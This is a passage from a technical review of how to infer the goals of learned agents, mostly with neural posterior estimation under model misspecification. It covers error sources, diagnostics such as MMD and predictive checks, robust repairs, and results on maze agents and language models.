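| Optimal | No error is harmless | No error is harmless |
| Boltzmann-rational | The real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | The real agent is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The real agent maximises causal entropy, with any weight on entropy |

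The Boltzmann-rational model thus tolerates many kinds of mistakes, provided that the best action is still the most frequent one, but a habit can make a worse action more frequent. Suppose the delivery agent has the same habit but a weight on time of 0.4, so it cares more about safety. It still takes the short route 64% of the time in situation A. The observer infers a weight of about 0.64 and wrongly concludes that the agent cares more about time.

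In Skalse and Abate's theorem, a wrong β does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies, because rewards can be any size. An observer who assumes twice the true β infers a reward half as large, which ranks policies in the same order. The delivery weights must sum to one, so they cannot all shrink together, and the error affects their balance instead. This is why, in the earlier finding, a wrong β can change which weight looks most probable.

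#### Small errors in the discount factor or dynamics

In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure how different two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order. It does not depend on the overall size of the reward or on changes, such as potential-based shaping, that never affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as very large.

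They prove that if the observer assumes a slightly wrong discount factor γ, or slightly wrong transition probabilities, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however small the error. The result for γ covers any behaviour model unaffected by shaping, including the three in the table, and requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next.

The error comes from assuming the wrong discount factor, γ. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 cannot distinguish a reward R from the shaped reward R + 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the agent really uses γ = 0.98, the shaping doesn't cancel completely, which leaves the equivalent of a bonus of 0.01 × Φ(s′) on each step. This bonus can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. If Φ is 1,000 in one corner of a maze, the agent gets a bonus of 10 for every step into that corner.

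This argument applies only if the family of rewards is large enough to include such shaping terms. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the family might avoid the problem, as long as it still contains the true reward. A family defined by a few weights on known objectives usually can't include an arbitrary Φ. An observer who restricts the family this way is therefore less likely to be misled by a slightly wrong γ, but more likely to leave out an objective.

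They also prove that, for any behaviour model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from rewards at nearly the maximum distance of 1. For example, two delivery agents that put weights of 0.499 and 0.501 on time take the short route in situation A 49.9% and 50.1% of the time. The first very slightly prefers safety and the second very slightly prefers time, so they rank the two routes in opposite orders.

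Confusing these two goals is harmless when predicting the agent's behaviour, but it matters much more when optimising the inferred reward, because an optimiser would always take the long route under one goal and always the short route under the other. This helps to explain why the two groups reach such different conclusions. Hong and colleagues measure distance between parameters, so they would count 0.499 and 0.501 as almost the same goal. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be small for rewards with opposite rankings. But they show only that some reward functions lead to large errors, and do not estimate how often that happens.

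#### Learning the agent's mistakes

The observer can try to learn a behaviour model instead of assuming one. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with several biases, including planning only a short way ahead and overconfidence about what will happen next. They assumed that each agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They also needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the agent is close to optimal, because the method could not otherwise distinguish a reward from its negative.

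Learning the agent's biases improved reward inference compared with assuming the wrong ones. However, the learned planner was a neural network that planned only approximately, and using it instead of an exact planner reduced accuracy by far more than learning the biases increased it. An exact calculation with a slightly wrong model of the agent can therefore give more accurate results than an approximate calculation with a more flexible model.

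### When the network has to extrapolate

All the errors described so far would occur even if the observer computed the posterior exactly. NPE can add another error, because training constrains the network's output only for records like the simulated ones. If the real record is unlike any of them, the network may return a value far from even the best-fitting wrong value.

Suppose the agent with the habit makes 1,000 deliveries in each situation and takes the short route 700 times in A and 561 times in B. No simulated agent takes the short route more than half the time on average in B, so even a population of millions would contain no similar record. An observer who multiplies action probabilities still gets a narrow posterior around 0.81. The network, by contrast, has to extrapolate, and its output may depend on details such as its architecture and random starting point.

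If the record covers only situation A, taking the short route 700 times in 1,000 is ordinary for a simulated agent. A well-trained network then returns 0.71, as the exact calculation does. The mismatch is the same, but it now causes only the first kind of error.

More data can also make extrapolation worse. A simulated agent could easily take seven short routes out of ten in A and six out of ten in B. The real agent's record becomes clearly different from the simulated records only as it grows.

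#### Comparing NPE with Monte Carlo sampling

Schmitt and colleagues measured this second error in a five-parameter version of the evidence-gathering model of human choices described earlier. They simulated 100 datasets from the model, then created three further conditions in which 10% of the responses were very fast guesses, very slow responses or a mixture. They analysed each dataset with both NPE and MCMC, using the original model, which does not include such responses. The table shows the distance between the two posteriors, which would be zero if they were identical.

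| Responses added to the data | Median distance between NPE and MCMC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.56 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 0.83 to 3.18 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 1.44 to 3.40 |

The network and MCMC used the same wrong model, so the model's bias cannot explain why the gap between their posteriors grew. Replacing one response in ten with a fast guess increased the gap roughly tenfold, while replacing the same share with slow responses only about doubled it. The amount of unusual behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much it will affect the network's posterior. The comparison does not show that MCMC came closer to the true parameters, because its posterior is correct only under the wrong model.

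In a simpler test, Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to estimate two averages from noisy measurements. One network reduced the data to two numbers, which is all the task requires, and another used four. When they changed the noise in the test data, the two-number network stayed almost as accurate, while the four-number network made larger errors. Its extra numbers contained information that was irrelevant to the averages but differed between the simulated and test data. A detailed record of a learned agent's behaviour can create the same problem.

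Errors can also be large when the test data come from a new category. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network to infer 20 features of handwriting style from images of the digits 0 to 4. On new images of those digits, its typical error was 0.109. On the digits 5 to 9, it ranged from 0.745 to 0.993, about seven to nine times as large.

#### Posteriors outside the prior

In *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023) applied NPE to data that a two-parameter model could not reproduce. The resulting posterior lay outside the range of the prior, an especially clear example of extrapolation. An exact posterior could never lie outside that range, because the prior is zero there. For the delivery agent, the equivalent would be an inferred weight on time of 1.3.

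Huang and colleagues argue that misspecification in simulation-based inference depends on how the observer summarises the data. For example, a symmetric bell-curve model can't reproduce skewed data, but it may match the data's mean and variance. If the summary contains only those two statistics, the network doesn't have to extrapolate.

This helps avoid extrapolation, but the inferred goal can still be wrong. For example, a simulated agent without habits can exactly reproduce one summary, the number of short routes in situation A, but using that summary leads to a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.5.

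MCMC is at least guaranteed to converge on the best-fitting value, but Chatha and colleagues point out that neural methods don't yet have a similar theoretical guarantee. They distinguish two situations that can make NPE inaccurate. In the first, the model could produce the real record, but so rarely that few simulations resemble it. More simulations would eventually help, though the number needed may be impractical. In the second, the model can't produce the record at all, so more simulations won't help.

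### Whether simulation-based inference is more exposed

With the same behaviour model and prior, neural posterior estimation (NPE) is more vulnerable to misspecification than IRL with an explicit likelihood and accurate sampling. The model's bias affects both methods, but NPE also has to extrapolate beyond its simulated training data. Rosso and Mayo warn that a mismatch can make posteriors overconfident, particularly with amortized neural methods.

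The comparison is closer for the other neural methods. Rosso and Mayo describe neural likelihood and ratio estimation as more robust to changes in the prior. A likelihood network trained on single deliveries also doesn't have to extrapolate for the agent with the habit, even if the agent's complete record is unlike any simulated one. Each delivery uses either the short or the long route, and both are common in training. The network would still lead to the wrong weight of 0.81, as the exact calculation does.

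Simulation is useful because it allows a better behaviour model. Suppose each simulated delivery agent has its own probability h of taking the short route out of habit. A record with 70% short routes in A could then come from an agent with w = 0.5 and h = 0.4, one with w = 0.71 and no habit, or one that cares only about safety and has h = 0.66. The posterior therefore stays wide, however many deliveries the agent makes in A. With enough deliveries in both A and B, it would narrow to the true values, because only one combination of w and h produces the short-route rates in both.

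An IRL observer could do the same in this example, because the formula for the short route becomes h + (1 − h) × P(short). As with the mice that always turned the same way, simulation has an advantage only when nobody can write the habits down as a formula. Even then, the better model has to remove more bias than the approximate inference adds, and Shah and colleagues' results show that this is not guaranteed. Supervised Reward Inference later matched or beat their method without learning a planner, which suggests that part of the loss came from their particular design.

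New agents trained with the same architecture and procedure could develop many of the same habits as the real agent. But if they all learned goals that the observer chose, and the real agent learned a proxy by accident, its habits may differ from theirs, and the network would have no examples to learn the difference from.

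## Detecting and reducing the mismatch

Calibration on simulated agents cannot measure how far they differ from the real one, so an observer also needs tests that use the real agent's behaviour. A sensible first test is to compare the real agent's recorded behaviour with that of the whole simulated population, because this does not require an inferred goal. The observer can then simulate agents with the inferred goals and compare their behaviour with the record. The most demanding test is to predict what the real agent will do in situations that were not used in the inference.

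### Comparing the real agent with the simulated population

Schmitt and colleagues compare real and simulated records using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity function k, which in a common version is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. If s and s′ are simulated records and r and r′ are real ones,

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(s, r)].

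Suppose the average similarity between two simulated records is 0.4. With a single real record, the middle term is 1, because the record is identical to itself. If its average similarity to the simulated records is 0.5, MMD² is 0.4 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. If it resembles none of them, MMD² is 1.4.

Raw trajectories are hard to compare this way, so Schmitt and colleagues compare the embedding network's summaries instead. During training, they add a penalty that makes the summaries of simulated records follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so that an unusual real record stands out.

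Even records from the simulator itself give an MMD above zero, so the observer needs a threshold. To find one, the observer draws many sets of simulated records, each as large as the real set, and computes the MMD for each. If the real set's MMD is higher than 95% of these values, the observer rejects the simulator, with a 5% risk of rejecting a correct one.

In the model of human choices described earlier, the MMD was 0.45 for 100 uncontaminated records. Contaminating 10% of the responses raised it to 1.18 when the contaminants were slow responses, 2.33 when they were a mixture and 2.68 when they were fast guesses. The error in the network's posterior rose in the same order, so a high MMD was a useful warning.

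#### What this comparison misses

The test can detect only differences that the summaries preserve. When the noise changed in the task of estimating two averages, the test gave a warning only for the network with four summary numbers, which also made the larger errors. An observer may therefore prefer a long summary if the main aim is to detect problems, and a short one if the main aim is to get stable estimates.

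The test is also weak when there are few real records, and a single learned agent provides only one. Schmitt and colleagues tested data from three versions of an epidemic model, each lacking one component. With one time series, the test detected the omission between 63% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the component, and with five it almost always did. Germany's real COVID-19 data passed the test, but a single series would also pass 37% of the time if the simulator were wrong about whether to include a group of carriers.

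If an observer splits one agent's log into ten parts to get more records, the parts will resemble one another more than the logs of ten different simulated agents do, because they all share the same goal. The observer therefore has to set the threshold by splitting the logs of individual simulated agents in the same way.

Chatha and colleagues propose a test for a single record. They train a normalising flow on the simulated records to estimate how probable each record is across the whole prior. The p-value is the share of simulated records that are less probable than the real one. They also train a classifier to distinguish simulated records from samples of the flow. If the classifier succeeds, the flow is inaccurate and the p-value is unreliable. Flows are designed for continuous data and may work poorly on very long records, so this test also works best on summaries.

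The delivery agent described earlier has equal weights and a 40% habit of taking the short route. The comparison can reveal this habit, but only if the log includes situations where the habit matters. If the log covers only situation A, 70 short routes in 100 deliveries is an ordinary result and the agent passes. If the log also contains 56 short routes in 100 deliveries in situation B, fewer than one simulated agent in 1,000 would have a less probable record.

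### Simulating agents with the inferred goals

The posterior predictive check does not detect the mismatch if the inference used only situation A. The observer chose the inferred weight on time, 0.71, to fit the 70 short routes in 100 seen there, so the weight predicts that same number.

If the inference uses both situations, the check fails. The best-fitting weight, 0.81, predicts counts of 78 and 41. The observed counts are 70, which is 1.8 standard deviations below the prediction, and 56, which is 3.1 above.

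Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, point out that a check can fail because the simulator is wrong or because the inference went wrong. To tell which, the observer can search directly for the goal parameters whose simulated behaviour is closest to the recorded behaviour. The inference network is at fault if these parameters fit well, and the simulator is at fault if even they fit poorly.

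Passing the check is weak evidence that the posterior is right. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) tested several methods on a model of tumour growth with deliberately altered data. Simulations from the standard NPE posterior came slightly closer to the observations than those from the paper's own method (average distances of 1.56 and 1.72). But the NPE posteriors were severely overconfident, while that method's were well calibrated.

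### Predicting behaviour in new situations

If the inference used only situation A, the observer can use the result to predict behaviour in situation B. With a weight of 0.71, the observer would expect 36 short routes in 100, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The real agent takes 56, more than four standard deviations higher. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the weight reduces the gap only to 3.7 standard deviations. With 25 deliveries instead of 100, the gap would be about two standard deviations, which could be chance.

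The best test situations are those where plausible explanations predict different behaviour. The table gives the expected number of short routes per 100 deliveries for three agents that behave identically in situation A. In a new situation, C, the long route is 1 unit faster and 1 unit safer.

| Agent | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on time 0.71, no habit | 70 | 36 | 12 |
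| Weight on time 0.5, habit on 40% of deliveries | 70 | 56 | 47 |
| Weight on time 0, habit on 66% of deliveries | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Situation C is especially useful because an agent without a habit takes the short route there 12 times in 100, whatever its weight. If the real agent takes it much more often, no goal in the family can explain the difference.

The test detects a mismatch but doesn't identify its cause. The unlogged road closures described earlier would also produce 70, 56 and 47 short routes, even if the agent had no habit. To distinguish the two causes, the observer has to check the road for closures or run the test with the long route open.

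Success in new situations is also limited evidence. The mouse that heads for the top-left corner will pass any number of tests in new mazes if the cheese is always in that corner. No test of behaviour can rule out Mindermann and Armstrong's alternative explanations, because they predict the same actions everywhere.

### Repairs that allow for an imperfect simulator

Statisticians have developed several ways to get more reliable posteriors from a simulator that is known to be wrong. Most of these methods come from sciences such as epidemiology and astronomy, so an observer has to check whether their assumptions suit a learned agent.

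#### Robust NPE with an explicit error model

Ward and colleagues treat the real record y as a clean record x, which the simulator could have produced, plus some error. Their method, robust neural posterior estimation (RNPE), averages the posterior over the clean records that might lie behind the real one:

p(θ | y) = E[ p(θ | x) ], with x drawn from p(x | y).

The observer trains an ordinary NPE network and a second network that learns which records are common in the simulated population. The observer then uses MCMC to find clean records that are common in that population and close to the real record, passes each one through the NPE network, and pools the results.

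The error model, called spike-and-slab, applies to summary statistics rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. It gives each statistic an even chance of being almost exactly right, with an error of about 0.01, or of having an error from a much wider distribution. Half of that distribution lies within 0.25 of zero, but it also allows very large errors. The method therefore gives each statistic a probability of being wrong, which helps the observer find the fault. In one test, Ward and colleagues moved 5% of an epidemic's weekend cases to the following Monday. RNPE identified the day-to-day correlation as the faulty statistic, and its posterior was much narrower than the one from NPE.

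Across 1,000 simulated observations per task, RNPE was less prone to overconfidence than NPE and tended to give the true parameters more probability. It did so even though its assumed error model was wrong in every task, so the error model does not have to be exact.

RNPE assumes that the error does not depend on θ, and its error model works best when some statistics are right. The delivery agent's habit violates both conditions. In situation A, the habit raises the short-route rate by 35 percentage points for an agent that cares only about safety, but by only 5 points for one that cares only about time. It also distorts both of the observer's statistics. A weight of 0.71 matches the count in A and misses the count in B by 20, while the true weight of 0.5 misses by 20 in A and 29 in B. A method that favours explanations with few errors will therefore tend to favour the wrong weight.

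#### Summaries that ignore what the simulator gets wrong

Huang and colleagues train the embedding network to leave out features that the simulator cannot reproduce. They add a penalty to the usual NPE loss:

L = L(NPE) + λ × MMD²(simulated summaries, real summary).

The NPE loss rewards summaries that help recover θ, and the penalty discourages summaries that make the real record look unusual. If λ is zero, the method is ordinary NPE. If λ is very large, the network gives every record the same summary, and the posterior equals the prior.

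The method recovered the parameters more accurately than NPE and RNPE in two time-series models with 10% or 20% of the data contaminated. On real radio measurements, the MMD between the data and the posterior's predictions was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for RNPE and 0.11 for NPE. However, Huang and colleagues chose λ in the artificial tests using extra data simulated at the true parameters, which an observer of a learned agent would not have. Training also uses the observed record, so the observer has to retrain the network for each new agent.

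For the delivery agent, the network could make the real record look ordinary by leaving situation B out of its summaries. The posterior would then concentrate around 0.71 again, and a population comparison based on the new summaries would no longer detect the mismatch. The observer should therefore run the diagnostics on separate summaries.

#### Preconditioned robust NPE

A broad prior can fill the training set with extreme behaviour. For example, some reward weights might produce agents that circle a maze for thousands of steps, and the network would waste much of its capacity on them. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) first concentrates the training data on simulations that resemble the real record, then applies RNPE.

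They select the simulations with either a short run of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) or a random forest, a collection of decision trees trained to predict the parameters. The forest gives more weight to simulations that more often end up in the same branch as the real record.

This selection does not bias the posterior, because the weight v(x) depends only on the record x and cancels out:

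v(x) p(θ, x) / [v(x) p(x)] = p(θ | x).

The same selection would bias a network that learns the likelihood, because it changes which records appear for each θ.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a one-parameter model with 5% contaminated data, using 20,000 simulations for each of 100 datasets. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the target value.

| Method | Selection by ABC | Selection by random forest | No selection |
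|---|---|---|---|
| With the error model | 98% | 85% | 30% |
| Without the error model | 17% | 19% | 0% |

Neither step was enough by itself. The forest version fitted the real growth data best for three of four tumours and tied for best on the fourth.

The method assumes that some simulations come reasonably close to the real record in the ways that matter. Kelly and colleagues stress that selection cannot produce behaviour outside the simulator's range. Their target value in the table was also the one that best matched the statistics they considered reliable. An observer of a learned agent would have to know which parts of its behaviour the simulator gets right.

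#### Learned error models

RNPE uses a fixed error model. O'Callaghan and colleagues instead learn one from many real observations whose parameters are unknown. Their method, robust variational neural posterior estimation (RVNP), has four steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the simulator's likelihood, and another to output the posterior.
2. Add an error model, a Gaussian distribution whose spread can vary with θ.
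3. Adjust the error model and the posterior network together to make the real observations as probable as possible.
4. Fix the error model, and train the posterior network further on simulated records with the learned errors added.

The method remains amortized, so the trained network can analyse each new record quickly. O'Callaghan and colleagues used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations for each task and tested the methods on 1,000 more observations. In the calibration scores below, zero is ideal, negative values mean overconfidence and positive values mean excessive caution.

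| Method | Tumour growth, cells missing | Epidemic, late reporting | Pendulum, extra noise | Starlight, unusual stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard NPE | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| NPE with an MMD penalty | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.39 | −0.24 |
| NPE with a fixed error model | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| RVNP | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The fixed error model worked well on two tasks and poorly on the others, while RVNP was never seriously overconfident. But RVNP gave poor coverage with very few real observations and became stable only above about 100, so a developer with hundreds of similar agents could use it but an observer with one agent could not.

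The Gaussian error models in these tests also add spread without shifting the average. The delivery agents' habit always pushes them towards the short route, so extra spread would widen the posterior but leave it off-centre. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest that other applications could include a shift. The observer would then need to know how the weights vary across the real agents, because a population with a shared habit can look like one that cares more about time.

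#### Score matching with a robustness guarantee

Some records contain a few absurd values. Suppose ten deliveries took 20 minutes each and a logging fault recorded an eleventh as 1,000 minutes. The average is then about 109 minutes, even though ten of the eleven deliveries took 20.

Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference*, limit the influence of such outliers. They train a network to estimate the probability density of an observation under each θ, as in neural likelihood estimation (NLE). They then replace the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss based on the score, the slope of the log density as the observation changes:

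posterior ∝ p(θ) × exp(−c × n × L(θ)).

Here n is the number of observations and c controls how much they count relative to the prior. The loss L measures how well the slopes under θ match the data, and it gives observations less weight the further they lie from the rest. The eleventh delivery would then have almost no effect.

Bharti and colleagues prove that their method is robust to outliers and describe this as the first such guarantee for amortized simulation-based inference. In an example with 10% outliers on one side of the data, the NLE posterior moved far from the correct scale and skewness, while theirs stayed centred on them. A faster version of their method produces a Gaussian posterior without MCMC, but it requires a Gaussian prior and a more restricted network.

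The guarantee covers outliers in independent, continuous observations. It could protect the analysis of travel times from logging faults, but it doesn't cover route choices, which are discrete and so have no slope to match. The delivery agent's habitual choices also don't stand out as outliers, because each looks like any other short route.

### What happens if the goal is missing

All five repairs assume that the goal parameters keep their meaning in the real system. O'Callaghan and colleagues state this assumption and warn that methods which force real and simulated data to look alike can improve predictions by changing what θ means. The assumption is often reasonable in science. For example, a real epidemic has an infection rate even if some cases are reported late.

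A learned agent may have no true value of θ. Suppose the observer's family describes how much a mouse values cheese compared with saving effort, but the mouse wants to reach the top-left corner. In 90 of 100 recorded mazes, the cheese is in that corner. In the other ten, the mouse runs past the cheese to the empty corner. A method that discounts unusual episodes could ignore those ten runs, which are the only ones that reveal the mouse's goal, and conclude with confidence that it wants cheese.

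The observer should therefore examine the unusual behaviour before using a robust method to reduce its influence. If the behaviour has a pattern, such as always running to the same corner, it may be a sign of a missing goal. In that case, the observer should add the goal to the family and repeat the inference. Robust methods are safer when the observer has independent evidence of an ordinary fault, such as a broken sensor.

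### Widening the simulated population

Another way to reduce the mismatch is to give the simulated agents more of the habits and biases that the real agent might have. The table shows what the delivery agent's observer gains by adding an unknown habit strength to the model, as in the previous section.

| Model | 100 deliveries each in A and B | 1,000 deliveries each in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| No habit | w between 0.71 and 0.91 | w between 0.78 and 0.84 |
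| Unknown habit | w between about 0.25 and 0.75 | w between about 0.42 and 0.58 |

These are approximate 95% intervals for a record that matches the real agent's average behaviour. The true weight, 0.5, lies outside both intervals in the first row and inside both in the second. But an observer who includes the habit needs far more data for a precise answer.

A model with two unknowns can often fit two short-route rates exactly, so a good fit in A and B is no longer a meaningful test. The observer needs a third situation, C, where the wider model predicts 47 short routes in 100. A very different result would mean that the model is still missing something.

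Varying how the simulated agents plan and train, as recommended earlier, covers some other biases. But a simulated population can only contain biases that somebody thought to include or that training happened to produce.

### Learning from agents whose goals are known

If nobody can describe the agent's mistakes, the observer can learn how goals lead to behaviour by observing real agents whose goals are known. Both Supervised Reward Inference and the learned planner from Shah and colleagues, described earlier, do this.

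When there are only a few candidate goals, a simpler approach is to train one network per goal to imitate agents that pursue it, then calculate how probable the new agent's actions are under each network. This needs neither a planner nor a formula for mistakes, because the networks copy the agents' habits along with the rest of their behaviour.

Suppose a developer has trained delivery agents with weights of 0.5 and 0.71, all with the same 40% habit as the agent under study. Agents with a weight of 0.5 take the short route in 70% of deliveries in A and 56% in B, and those with a weight of 0.71 take it in 82% and 62%. The real agent took the short route in 70 of 100 deliveries in A and 56 of 100 in B, a record about 130 times as probable with a weight of 0.5 as with 0.71. The habit no longer misleads the observer, because both groups have it.

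#### When such agents are available

An agent's developer can obtain comparable agents most easily, because they can repeat the training with the same architecture, environment and procedure but different rewards. This is practical for small agents. For large ones, the developer may have the resources for only a few extra training runs, which are enough to compare two or three candidate goals but too few to train a general inference network.

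As with simulated agents, the developer has to label each comparison agent by the goal it shows in tests, not by the reward it was trained on. This also lets the developer include agents that picked up their goals by accident. For example, the developer can train many mice with the cheese nearly always in the corner, then move the cheese and see which mice follow it. Mice that still go to the corner probably share more habits with a real agent that learned a proxy than mice rewarded for reaching the corner do. However, the labels can be wrong if the list of candidate goals used to design the tests leaves out an agent's actual goal.

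The comparison agents should also make the same mistakes as the agent under study. The developer can partly check this by setting aside some comparison agents with different random seeds or training histories and trying to infer their goals. If the method fails on them, it is unlikely to work on the agent under study.

An outside observer usually cannot retrain the agent. If they can still run it, testing it in situations where the candidate goals predict different behaviour often takes less work than building a comparison group. If they have only old logs, they cannot test it either, and a wide posterior from a varied simulated population may be the most they can justify.

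## Results on trained policies and language models

Most attempts to infer the goals of learned agents use agents the researchers trained themselves, so they can compare the inferred goal with the training reward. If the two disagree, either the inference has failed or the agent has learned a goal other than that reward, and the comparison alone doesn't show which. For a small maze-solving agent, researchers can find out by testing what it heads for. For language models, they have mostly had to rely on the training reward, and in one study they had no known answer to compare with.

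### Observers trained on populations of agents

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network that is an early example of an observer that learns from a population of agents. It learns from examples how to interpret behaviour and needs no formula for how agents choose. ToMnet is named after theory of mind, the psychological term for the ability to work out what others want and believe.

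Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, compared ToMnet with their own method. In their grid world, an agent called Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other, which gives 45 possible goals. A second agent, Bob, wants either to help or to hinder her, but must first infer which blocks she wants. The observer watches both agents and must infer Bob's goal. They trained ToMnet with the cross-entropy loss, which neural posterior estimation (NPE) also uses, so with enough simulated agents it should in principle learn the posterior.

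The other method uses a network only to propose likely goals for Alice. It then uses planning to calculate how well each proposal explains the behaviour, which is the importance sampling described earlier. With six proposals, it was about as accurate as an exact calculation over all 90 combinations of Alice's and Bob's goals. The proposal network identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess. ToMnet did poorly, which Jha and colleagues attribute to its lack of planning and of explicit reasoning about what Bob infers.

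This comparison favours the planning method because the method had a perfect behaviour model, which an observer of a learned agent does not have. Alice and Bob were programs that chose their actions by search, and the method used the same planners to evaluate its proposals.

### What maze agents learned to prefer

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 298 agents whose goals came from reinforcement learning. Each agent saw an image of a maze and earned a reward for reaching an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others then trained on a second. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

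Brown and Young tested what each agent had learned to prefer by putting it in mazes containing two objects and recording which one it reached first. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, made 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

They first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. They gave each object a score and assumed that

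P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

This is a Boltzmann-rational model, and it may not fit an agent's choices. Under the model, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Training did not require this consistency. Each maze contained only one rewarded object, so the reward did not depend on how an agent would choose between other pairs.

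The agents' preferences often differed from those the training reward would suggest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although an agent trained on red diamonds had a stronger preference for red than for diamonds. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second reward was unrelated to them.

#### Goals as a few latent variables

Brown and Young then tried to predict the preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten latent variables, w, which change during a simulated training run. The value of an object is

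v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's colour and shape and S is a table of numbers that controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−v)).

Each training stage adjusts w to increase P + τh(P) for the rewarded object, where h is the entropy of P and the constant τ keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops when the rewarded object's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the value stops at 1.43 and the simulated agent reaches its goal 81% of the time.

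The stage also changes the values of all other objects. If g is the rewarded object and o is another one, then

new v(o) = old v(o) + (1/τ − old v(g)) × sim(o, g) / sim(g, g).

The similarity sim(o, g) equals φₒ · SSᵀφ_g, so it comes directly from the fitted S. The table applies the formula to three training histories. It assumes that all values start at zero (in the fitted model they start slightly lower) and that each stage runs to completion.

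| Object | Trained on red cross | Trained on red diamond | Trained on red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 0.60 | 1.86 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| Blue diamond | −0.12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The agents in the last two columns have the same final training stage, but only the one that trained on red crosses first still values a blue cross. It also learned less about diamonds, because it already valued red, which gave red diamonds some value. The model predicts that this agent prefers red crosses to the red diamonds it was most recently rewarded for reaching.

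The model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. The table compares the errors of this model and several alternatives, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and predicted choices.

| Prediction | Adjustable numbers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome equally likely | 0 | 0.368 |
| Model that uses only the last training stage | 57 | 0.204 |
| Model that ignores the order of the stages | 57 | 0.153 |
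| Full model | 57 | 0.151 |
| Feature values fitted to each agent's own choices | 2,980 | 0.125 |

The full model achieves about 89% of the improvement from fitting each agent separately, with far fewer parameters. Brown and Young fitted those parameters to all the agents' choices, but when they held out a quarter of the training histories and predicted those agents' choices, the error barely changed (0.153). A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted those with two fairly well, with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities. But including the order of the stages added almost nothing to the overall fit, even though individual agents showed clear order effects, so the model probably doesn't describe order effects correctly.

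#### Whether the model could supply a simulator

Latent policy gradients predict an agent's preferences from its training rather than its behaviour, but an observer could still use the model for goal inference by generating a population of simulated agents. The observer would draw many training histories, compute the resulting object values, simulate choices and train an inference network on the pairs of values and choices. Each simulated stage takes 100 updates of ten numbers instead of three million steps of reinforcement learning. The population would also include agents with accidental goals, such as a liking for crosses left over from an earlier stage. Labelling those agents by their latest reward would give the wrong goal.

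But the model gives the probability of every choice by a formula, so an observer could use it in an ordinary Bayesian calculation, without an inference network. It might be most useful as a source of a realistic prior over goals. The model predicts only which object an agent reaches, so it cannot produce the routes that many records contain.

A more serious problem is that the model gives all agents with the same history the same preferences, so a network trained on the simulated population would probably be overconfident. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so their data do not directly show how much identically trained agents differ. The fitted numbers also apply to one network architecture, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze.

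The 298 real agents may be more useful for simulation-based inference (SBI) than the model. There are too few of them to train most inference networks, but an observer could infer each agent's preferences from some of its choices and check whether the posterior predicts the others.

#### Agents that are still learning

Brown and Young tested their agents after training had finished. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies agents whose policy changes while the observer watches. It proposes copying the agent's policy at successive points in training and using the copies to train a network that estimates the reward. The agent's early mistakes can be informative, because the direction in which its policy improves also depends on the reward. The method worked on simple motion-planning problems.

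### Rewards inferred from changes in a language model

A language model's reply is a choice among an enormous number of possible texts, so an observer cannot compare it with every alternative. Two studies avoid this by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. Developers usually penalize the new model for moving too far from the original. If π₀ is the original model, κ is the strength of the penalty and R is the reward, the best new model for a prompt x gives a reply y with probability

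π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/κ) / Z(x).

The normalizing constant Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it cancels in a comparison. Suppose an observer has two replies to the same prompt, a and b, and knows that one came from each model. Then

P(a came from the new model) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(x, a) − R(x, b))/κ)).

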